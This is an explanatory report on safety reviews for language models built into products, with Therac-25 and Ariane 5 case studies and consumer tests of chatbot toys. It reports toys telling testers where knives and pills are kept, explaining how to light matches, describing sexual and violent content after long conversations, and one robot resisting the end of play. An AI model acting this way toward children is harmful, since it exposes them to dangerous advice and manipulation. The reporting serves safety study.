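# Should putting a language model into a hardware product trigger a new safety review?

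## What changes when a language model goes into a product

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces replies, code or commands from open-ended input. Companies offer these models as chatbots on websites and phones, and also build them into toys, cars, household appliances, robots and medical devices. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The integrator, such as a toymaker or a carmaker, builds the model into its product. This step is called embedding, whether the model runs inside the product or the product connects to it over the internet.

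Developers test their language models before release, mostly as general-purpose software. The question is whether putting a model into a product creates risks that those tests did not cover, and whether someone should therefore have to evaluate the finished product separately. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model itself upstream safety and work on the product in use downstream safety. The upstream frameworks it examines, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Downstream work starts with how a particular machine could fail, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and traces the possible causes. A model can pass every capability test even if no one has checked what happens when a four-year-old talks to it.

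### How embedding works

Arm's *Overview*, the chip designer's tutorial on building a voice assistant for Android phones, describes a typical sequence. The microphone records a waveform, software cuts it into short frames, and a neural network works out the most likely words. The language model receives those words as text and writes a reply, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. Because the text leaves out the sound of the voice, the model cannot detect from it that, for example, the speaker is a small child. Other models take in and produce sound themselves. LiveKit, which sells software for voice agents, says these models have a delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 600 for the chain of separate parts, but allow less control over what happens between input and output.

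The model also receives text that the user did not say, called the system prompt, which gives standing instructions about what the product is, how it should talk and what it should avoid. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a research system in which children design their own talking toys. ToyTalk's system prompt opens with an administrative directive and a safety directive, and the toy's profile and persona come later. The model receives the conversation as the 12 most recent messages and a running summary of what came before.

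An integrator can also put filters around the model, which are separate programs that check what goes in or comes out and block some of it. Instructions, filters and hard limits are all guardrails, meaning they are intended to keep the model's output within bounds. By default, Arm's assistant shortens the wait by speaking as soon as a sentence, or part of one, is ready, so a filter that needed to read the whole reply would act after the assistant had started speaking.

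The model may run on a distant server or on the product itself. The assistant in Mercedes-Benz's CLA car needs a good data connection to work well, according to InsideEVs' *I Tried Mercedes' New In-Car AI Assistant*. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, can use a model on a computer in the home. Its setup page, *Ollama*, offers a small model by default and warns that smaller models are more likely to make mistakes. An integrator who wants a product to work offline may therefore end up with a weaker model than the one people know from the website.

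### Models that talk and models that act

Some products only speak, but in others the model's reply can turn on a heater or move an arm through a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, describes how tool calls work. The integrator's software sends the model the user's words and a list of tools, such as one that looks up the weather or one that issues a refund. If the model selects a tool, it returns the tool's name and the settings to use. The integrator's code carries out the action, sends the result back to the model and receives a final reply to pass on. In a machine, the tool might start a motor, but the model only produces text, and the integrator's program determines whether that text moves anything.

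A small change in setup is enough for a language model to control devices as well as talk. Home Assistant suggests that users set up the same model twice, once without tools, for conversation, and once with tools, for controlling the house. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that the owner must also choose which devices the assistant can reach, so that nobody accidentally opens a lock or garage door by voice. A safety test of the model alone would give the same result for the setups with and without tools.

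Tests of a model's replies can also miss harm that comes from its actions. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is told "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." A filter that looks for dangerous language would let this harmless sentence through, but the danger is in where the robot leaves the knife. In the study's tests, three proprietary reasoning models showed safety awareness in 71 to 81% of cases, while proprietary models without reasoning and open-source reasoning models stayed below 57%. An earlier benchmark, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), found a similar weakness. Models averaged 88.7% at judging whether a described risk was highly severe, but the best of them reached only 74% at judging whether an action was safe to carry out. Models have improved quickly since then,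 and current ones would probably score higher, but only a test of actions can measure the gap between recognising a danger in words and choosing a safe action.

### One model in three places

OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, powered ChatGPT on the web and, according to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*, the Kumma teddy bear. Mercedes-Benz also based the assistant in its CLA car on GPT-4o, with Google's Gemini for navigation. The table shows what differs between the three products in ordinary use.

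| Condition | Website | Teddy bear | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone who can read and type | A young child | A driver or passenger |
| Surroundings | A desk, a sofa | A bedroom, perhaps with no adult in it | A moving car |
| Authority over physical parts | None | None beyond the loudspeaker | Cabin temperature, for example |
| Screen and warnings | Text, links, reminders | None | A screen the driver should not be reading |
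| Length of use | Often a few messages | As long as the child wants to play | The length of the drive |
| Who can update it or switch it off | The model developer; the user can close the page | Model developer and toymaker; a parent, if one is there | Model developer and carmaker; the driver |

The best-measured change is in who the user is. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions of the sort children ask, such as whether it is okay to lie if it makes someone happy. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safety and for fitness for ages 7 to 11. With no sign that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the system prompt said that the user was a child aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8 and the best scored 4.98. The models could evidently answer a child well, but whether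 they did depended largely on one sentence from the integrator. If a toy's system prompt includes that sentence and the test's does not, the test will underrate the toy, and in the reverse case it will overrate it.

The same machine can pose different dangers in different settings. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so McDermid and colleagues would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026), a study of food-safety errors in language models, similarly notes that a cooking method that is low-risk for a healthy adult may be dangerous for someone who is pregnant or has a severe allergy. The study tested stand-alone models, where a person can still ignore bad advice, and leaves models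 that control kitchen equipment to later work.

A product without a screen keeps the safeguards trained into its language model but loses those built into ChatGPT. For example, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that OpenAI has trained its models to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. Reminders to take a break during long sessions, however, are a feature of ChatGPT. So are parental controls and age prediction, which OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes as product-level safeguards. A toymaker who wants similar features has to build them.

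Guardrails can weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Those figures are for ChatGPT, and a product that handles conversations differently may not see the same gain. Home Assistant, for instance, keeps 20 messages by default and drops older ones, so an early sign of distress could be gone by the time it matters.

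A company can add or change a language model after a product is sold. Mercedes-Benz added ChatGPT to existing cars through a software update (Neowin, *Mercedes‑Benz is rolling out ChatGPT-powered MBUX Voice Assistant to three million vehicles*). In the CLA, over-the-air updates can reach the whole vehicle, including its safety assistance systems, according to Carsales. Changing the model can be even simpler, because each request to OpenAI's interface specifies which model should answer it. A toymaker whose own server sends the requests could give every bear it has sold a different model by editing one line.

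### Hazard, risk and a new safety review

Product safety has established terms for most of these changes. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are, whether the hazardous event occurs, and how well they can avoid or limit the harm. Several rows of the table list changes that affect this probability without altering the model. For example, hours of play increase exposure, and a child who cannot recognise a bad answer is less able to avoid its effects.

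Intended use is what the maker says the product is for, who should use it and where. Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably expect, and ISO/IEC include the predictable behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities. People can misuse a toaster in a limited number of ways, but a child can ask anything of a toy bear that uses a language model to answer open-ended questions, so labelling the bear "for storytelling" does little to limit what the maker should expect.

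A new safety review is a documented evaluation of the finished product before sale, in addition to testing the model alone. Such an evaluation could follow the steps in the ISO/IEC guide, which are to identify the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then each hazard, and then to estimate the risk and reduce it until it is tolerable. The guide ranks safe design as the best way to reduce risk, followed by protective devices and then information for the user, because protective devices can fail and people may not follow instructions. In a house with a language model, for example, leaving the front-door lock off the list of tools the model can use is safe design, a filter on the model's commands is a protective device, and a leaflet in the box is information for the user.

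The integrator, an outside tester or a regulator could carry out the review. McDermid and colleagues report that in traditional safety engineering, the product's developers do much of the analysis and others scrutinise it, with more independence as the potential for harm grows. Both groups need to see the design, but an integrator who rents a model over the internet sees little of it. The model developer, meanwhile, does not know what every customer is building. OpenAI says that developers who build on its models are best placed to understand the risks of their own products.

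### Three possible answers

One answer is to do a new safety review every time a language model goes into a hardware product. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) summarises an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that supports this. They argue that a model, like a computer, cannot be made incapable of misuse, so efforts that look only at the model are limited. Engineering experience also supports reviewing each product. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that carmakers might fit singly or in several arrangements, and found it harder to analyse the motor for every possible use than to analyse an actual design. The objection is cost, because a refrigerator that tells jokes would need a review just as a medical pump would.

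A product maker could also rely on the model's existing evaluation. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, though others belong to the system or its setting. A toymaker lacks the means to repeat a biological weapons evaluation and would gain little from trying. But the existing evaluation may not cover a toy bear's speech recognition, system prompt or user. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 discussion paper would leave device makers responsible for showing that their devices are safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

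The remaining option is to require a review only when stated conditions change, and the rows of the table are candidates for those conditions. This would exempt the refrigerator and cover the pump, provided that someone writes the conditions well and that the integrator, who would often apply them, does so honestly. It also raises the possibility that hardware is the wrong criterion. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) lists twelve uses of AI products, all of them software, with a possible harm for each, such as a wrong dosage in clinical notes or an unauthorised purchase by a shopping assistant. These harms are illustrations, not recorded incidents. A rule based on conditions could cover some of these uses while exempting many gadgets.

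Whichever answer a law, standard or company policy adopts, it has to settle four questions, and they allow a comparison between rules as different as those for toys and for cars:

1. **What sets off a review?** The condition that makes one obligatory is the trigger. It might be a new kind of user, a new physical function or simply the sale of a new product.
2. **Who reviews?** An integrator checking its own work and a regulator with the power to refuse a sale are very different reviewers.
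3. **What do they test?** They might test the model's replies alone, or the whole product with its microphone, system prompt, filters and motors connected.
4. **What happens after a model update?** Safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on the decision to put a product into service and looked less closely at later changes, McDermid and colleagues note. Language models change much faster than the machines that practice grew up around, and the company making the change may not be the one that sold the product.

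## Two failures of reused software: Therac-25 and Ariane 5

Engineers reused tested software in new machines long before language models existed, and investigators have documented two of the resulting failures in unusual detail. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Both ran code from earlier machines, where it had caused no known disaster, and the makers had reviewed both new machines before they went into use.

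### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its history from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. AECL based its software on the program for an older machine, the Therac-6, and also reused routines from the Therac-20. Both older machines could work without a computer; the computer only made them more convenient to use. They also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that keep the beam off when something is wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the interlocks.

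A turntable inside the Therac-25 moved the equipment for each type of treatment into the path of the beam. For electron treatment, magnets on the turntable spread the beam to a safe concentration. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a filter absorbed much of the output. If the stronger beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

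On March 21, 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. By then the program had begun to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. Because of a coding error, it checked for changes only near the start of that period, so it kept the X-ray settings. Another part of the program, running at the same time, detected the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of two processes. The patient was prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same error caused an overdose in a second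 patient at Tyler, who died three weeks later.

An overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain counter was not zero. A setup routine added one to the counter each time it ran, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

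The Tyler bug was also in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the machine's fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it. After the news from Tyler, he found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug. Independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The Therac-20's safe record was evidence only that the code was safe with those circuits, but AECL reused the code in the Therac-25 without them.

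Reuse was one of several problems. A single programmer wrote the software and left little documentation, and Leveson and Turner do not trace the counter error to the older machines. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification, that the computer would select the wrong energy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a filing to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another review that relied on the software's record would probably have missed the errors too.

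After the second Yakima accident, the FDA decided that fixing the known bugs was not enough, because it could not find every way the software might fail. AECL's final plan therefore added hardware, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does.

### Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 software had a limit that was harmless on Ariane 4, the previous rocket. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

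One routine in this software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the ground team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

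During the flight, the routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that hardware had failed and the backup unit could take over. But the backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. About two seconds later, the rocket was at such a steep angle to the airflow that it broke apart.

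The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload down, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit under the conditions of that flight path.

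The supplier tested the unit rigorously in isolation. The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight. It had at first planned to include the real units in them, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the problem.

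Ariane 4 flew until 2003, with 113 successful launches and three failures, according to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015). The Ariane 5 accident did not show that the software was unsuitable for the older rocket, so the accident is a clearer example than the Therac-25 of how a change in surroundings can make working code dangerous.

### Safety as a property of the system

Leveson and Turner drew a general lesson from the Therac-25: "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". They call it naive to assume that reused or off-the-shelf software is safer because it has had a lot of use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies Leveson's later work on system safety to AI. That work treats safety as an emergent property, which depends on how the parts of a system, including the people, interact. An accident can happen even if every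 part meets its specification. The paper also gives a more recent example of relying on a record from elsewhere. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim about AI models, but mainly for a different reason. A phishing email may be an ordinary message that asks someone to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Their argument is mostly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. Leveson's argument is more relevant to a toy or a car, where accidents are a large concern. Narayanan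 and Kapoor also accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them.

Later writers disagree about how far to take the claim. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements in either direction and argues that deciding where to intervene takes careful judgement. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that models cannot be safe in isolation and that for many safety-critical uses the logical choice may be a simpler system instead of general-purpose AI. The two historical cases do not support such a strong conclusion. Interlocks would probably have prevented the Tyler deaths, and a realistic simulation would have revealed the problem with Ariane 5, but neither measure required giving up the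 reused software.

Two disasters also cannot show how often reuse fails, because nobody sets up an inquiry when reused code works. Reuse is common. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 30 respondents, 63% said their projects reused at least 30% of the code for autonomous functions. Most of that code may work well in its new setting, and newly written code has risks too, because it has no track record. Leveson and Turner think a clean rewrite may often be safer, but the Ariane engineers had a sensible reason to leave working code alone.

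The cases support a narrower claim, that a good record is evidence only about the conditions in which the software was used. But the maker may not know which of those conditions mattered. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, has rules on when carmakers may reuse a component, but a toymaker that buys access to a language model has to work this out for itself.

### Which test results carry over

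A test result should carry over to a new product if nothing it depended on has changed. For instance, whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen depends mainly on its training, and putting the model in a teddy bear does not change that training. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that further training or the software around a model can produce capabilities that nobody listed in the requirements. An integrator who retrains the model on chemistry papers, or connects it to a specialised database, should not rely on the earlier result.

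The table applies this reasoning to some common kinds of test.

| What the test measures | What the result depends on | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Mainly training | Yes, unless the integrator retrains the model or adds tools or information |
| Refusal of requests that are harmful in any setting | Training, but also the system prompt and the length of the conversation | Largely, though a short check is worthwhile |
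| Frequency of factual errors | Training, the questions people ask and the sources the model can search | Partly |
| Suitability of replies for the user | The system prompt, the filters and who the user is | Not if any of these differ |
| Safety of physical actions | The tools, the machine and its surroundings | No, unless the test used the same machine in similar surroundings |

A measured failure rate may also stay the same in a new setting but no longer be acceptable there. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

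Integrators can apply this rule only if they know what the earlier test covered, which can be unclear even to specialists. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not tell whether Google DeepMind's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. After the Ariane accident, the Inquiry Board recommended that suppliers state every restriction on the use of their equipment. A model developer could similarly publish the languages, system prompts, tools and conversation lengths it had tested. A carmaker could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the model with a tool for opening windows.

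### How a language model differs from fixed code

The Ariane engineers could list seven risky variables and ask how large each might become. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, because a user can say anything to it, and there is no known limit, like 32,767, beyond which its answers go wrong. Models also usually generate their words partly at random. The same question might get ten good answers and then a bad one, so a single successful test proves little. The Ariane project could have added the rocket's trajectory to the specification as a set of numbers, but no one can fully specify what a language model should do. A toymaker, for example, cannot write down every suitable reply to a four-year-old.

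Fixed code can also be unpredictable in practice, so language models worsen an existing problem with testing. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise typing quickly before he could trigger it at will. An FDA official later said that Therac-25 machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on such precise timing.

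Language models also make a good safety record less reliable over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but another company may update a product's language model outside the product owner's control. A toy could have been used safely for a year, but mostly with a model that the developer has since replaced. Meanwhile, people may become less careful. A post on Simon Willison's website warns that companies drop human oversight of language models because "it worked last time". The Therac-25 operators had similarly grown used to error messages that had never led to harm. When the machine paused during the first Tyler overdose, the operator pressed the key to continue.

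Language models have one advantage over the alignment routine, which could not take into account that it was on a faster rocket. A model can adjust to its surroundings if someone describes them, as Arif and colleagues found when the system prompt included the user's age.

*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) proposes accepting that a model's output is unpredictable and surrounding the model with software that enforces fixed rules. The Therac-20's circuits worked on the same principle, as does a heater's independent hardware cut-out. But someone has to define the dangerous state in advance. An engineer can do that for a radiation beam or a temperature, but not for all the bad advice a toy might give a child. For products that only talk, a review has to rely more on testing conversations.

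## Chatbot toys: failed tests, withdrawn products and state bans

Consumer groups and journalists have bought toys that use language models, talked to them and published the results. No US rule had required the makers to test what the toys might tell a child before selling them.

### What US toy standards cover

US rules require an outside party to test and certify any product designed mainly for children aged 12 or under, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the annual toy-safety report of the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer advocacy group. A 2008 law requires outside testing against ASTM F963, the standard specification for toy safety, and toys have to meet more than 100 tests and standards in all. For example, a toy may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, and a toy for children aged seven or under may not have sharp edges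 that a child could reach in normal use or after foreseeable damage. Other rules cover magnets, small parts and batteries.

These rules allow for rough handling by children, but they cover the toy as a physical object, so a laboratory could certify a talking bear without asking it a question. In December 2026, the United States still had no rules to stop language models in toys from discussing unsuitable subjects, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026).

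Older talking toys were easier to check. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent a child's words to a server, which picked the most relevant reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. A reviewer could in principle have read every line before the doll went on sale. A language model composes a new reply each time, so a reviewer can only sample its conversations.

### PIRG's tests in November 2025

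PIRG bought four toys, each for less than $200. Kumma is a teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. Curio's Grok is a stuffed rocket, unrelated to the language model of the same name. Miko 3 is a small robot with wheels and a screen, and Robot MINI is a simpler plastic robot. Robot MINI could not stay connected to the internet, so the researchers could fully test only the other three. Curio marketed its rocket for ages 3 to 12, and Miko marketed its robot for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age range.

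PIRG's researchers talked to the toys themselves, and no children took part. In tests of sensitive topics, they set the user's age to 5 on the rocket and the robot; Kumma had no age setting. They asked where to find dangerous household objects and asked about sex, drugs and violence, both at the start of conversations and later in longer ones, which lasted ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys that they had to leave, to see how the toys would respond.

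Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With that model, it told the researchers where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also advised them to ask an adult. Owners could choose a different model on FoloToy's website. With Mistral Large, Kumma explained step by step how to light a match, and added that matches were for grown-ups.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex and drugs. In longer conversations, Kumma with GPT-4o discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up others the researcher had not mentioned. OpenAI has admitted a similar problem in long conversations with ChatGPT.

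The other two toys did better in long conversations, apparently for different reasons. Curio's rocket kept to its limits and would not discuss weapons, even in a game about Norse warriors. Miko 3 usually didn't remember what the user had just said, so each question effectively started a new conversation. Murray and colleagues note that this might make the robot less engaging, but it also left fewer ways for unsuitable subjects to come up. In the ISO/IEC guide's terms, a short memory counts as safe design and a filter only as a protective device.

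At least three of the four toys seemed to rely partly on some version of ChatGPT, so the toymakers' own work probably explains much of the difference between them. But PIRG could not establish exactly which models Curio and Miko were using, and a better model may explain part of the difference. The missing age setting may also have made Kumma's answers worse, given how much Arif and colleagues improved models' answers by telling them the user was a child. Parents could type in information about their child, but Kumma did not seem to use it. The report does not compare the answers of Kumma's two models to the same set of questions, so it does not show which model was safer.

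Some of the faults had little to do with the language model, so OpenAI and Google would not have found them by testing their models. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. Miko's paid subscription offered daily time limits, but the robot kept working past the 30-minute limit the researchers set, because the limit covered only part of the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

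Miko 3 also did not readily end conversations. When a researcher said "I want to play with my friends," it started a music video. PIRG could not tell whether the manufacturer, Miko, had intended this. If so, a reviewer looking only for errors would have approved it.

### Kumma's suspension and return

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Those policies require companies that build on OpenAI's models to keep minors safe. OpenAI had told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, but toymakers were putting them into products for much younger children.

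Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, conducted an internal safety audit and then changed the toy. By December 2025 the bear was on sale again. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) says PIRG then reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. The article adds that the terms of OpenAI's suspension remained undisclosed. Because FoloToy's audit was internal, PIRG's follow-up is the main independent evidence that the changes worked.

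The bear's current model is harder to identify. Giella (2026), in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*, describes FoloToy's toys as powered by ChatGPT, but also reports PIRG's finding that FoloToy had become less transparent about the model after fixing the weak guardrails. A parent therefore cannot know whether the bear still runs the model that PIRG checked in December 2025.

The suspension also applied only to OpenAI's own models, and owners of Kumma could already switch to one of Mistral's. The match-lighting instructions had come from the Mistral setting, which OpenAI did not control.

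### Later tests and withdrawn products

In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families, published its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Miko 3, Bondu and Grem, the last of which is another of Curio's plush toys. Staff set up child accounts with ages from 6 to 13, asked the toys prepared questions and also played with them freely. They scored the replies against the organisation's own rubric for age-appropriateness and judged 27% of them unsuitable for children, although all three toys had guardrails. The unsuitable replies included content about drugs and self-harm, risky advice and unsafe role play.

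The 27% depends heavily on what the testers asked. More questions about dinosaurs and fewer about drugs would have produced a lower figure from the same toys. Common Sense Media contrasts it with a survey in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the 27% is a share of replies, while the 4% is a share of parents, so the two aren't directly comparable. The survey figure is probably too low, because another 33% of those parents were unsure whether it had happened, but that doesn't make 27% a good estimate of what a child hears in an ordinary week.

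PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, published in November. Two of them, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny and GoLabs' AI Panda, described sexual activity in detail, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). Another toy took photographs even though the researchers had turned on a setting meant to prevent this. Miko 3 had improved. It protested less often when a tester ended the conversation, and parents could now turn its chatbot off completely.

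NBC News ran its own tests the same month on toys including the AI Pixie Paw, a plush cat that Contixo advertised for storytelling and "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. The cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail (Tangermann, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, 2026). GoLabs' panda explained where in a home someone might find a gun. Some toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning, and others had trouble spelling "apple".

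Retailers acted before any regulator did. After NBC News contacted them, Walmart, Target and Macy's withdrew the cat, and Amazon later did the same. Amazon and Walmart also withdrew the bunny and the panda. Macy's said it had received no customer complaints about the products it removed, but this is weak evidence that children were unharmed, because a parent in another room will not hear what a toy says. Contixo removed the cat from its own website and did not answer several requests for comment.

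On November 23, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. By early December, Amazon had removed products from at least eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay (Giella, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026). It removed toys that had done fairly well in tests as well as those that had failed. The brands included Curio and Miko, even though PIRG had described the guardrails on Curio's rocket as strong and had seen improvements in Miko 3. AI companions for adults stayed on sale, and Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys.

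Amazon now says brands must get approval before they sell AI toys in its store, and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. This is close to a new safety review, triggered by the sale of an AI toy and run by a retailer. But Fairplay says it is unclear how the approval will work, and wants Amazon to make the process public and involve experts in child development. Walmart says it blocks AI toys for children that do not meet its certification requirements, but it listed the Pixie Paw until a news organisation contacted it.

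Miko defended its product, telling Giella that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks, that it holds kidSAFE+ COPPA certification, and that PIRG's 2026 report found its guardrails the most consistent. PIRG's finding is the strongest evidence of the three because it comes from a critic. Outsiders can't easily check an internal benchmark. COPPA is the US law on children's online privacy, so the certification is probably better evidence of how Miko handles data than of what its robot tells children.

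### How far to trust the tests

PIRG and Common Sense Media tested between three and seven toys in each round, and the testers were adults who deliberately looked for problems. PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way its researchers did. The toys also gave different answers to the same question at different times, and PIRG calls its published examples simply a sample. Nobody has measured how often a chatbot toy gives a child a harmful answer in ordinary play, or how often a child acts on one.

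The tests show that the failures can happen, and toy safety has long relied on evidence of that kind. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counts an object as a small part if it fits inside a cylinder 2.25 inches long and 1.25 inches wide, even if no child has ever swallowed one like it. But the CPSC also has injury records to show which hazards deserve a rule. Before it restricted high-powered magnets in 2022, it knew of about 26,600 people treated in emergency rooms and at least seven deaths. Regulators have no comparable figures for bad conversations, which would be hard to collect because a frightened or misinformed child seldom ends up in an emergency room.

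Adult testers can miss problems that come up when real children play. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a study in which University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with a leading AI toy. When a three-year-old told the toy, "I'm sad," it misheard, cheerfully called itself a happy little bot and invited the child to pick another subject. Asking the toy about knives and matches would not have revealed this problem. The cause was apparently speech recognition, and an adult who speaks clearly might never trigger it. Observing 14 children was enough to find a problem worth fixing, and the Cambridge team wants companies to test these toys with children before release.

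PIRG advises parents to test a toy for at least an hour, because guardrails that hold for 15 minutes may fail later. But FoloToy can change the model in its Kumma bear after the sale, so an hour of good behaviour in December is weak evidence of how the bear will behave in June.

### The California and New York laws

Two states have banned the sale of most chatbot toys for several years. California's law, Senate Bill 867, came first. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, originally wanted it to cover toys for anyone under 18, according to his *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*. The legislature passed a version that covers children under 16, according to his *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) lists it as Chapter 189 of that year's statutes, dated September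 10.

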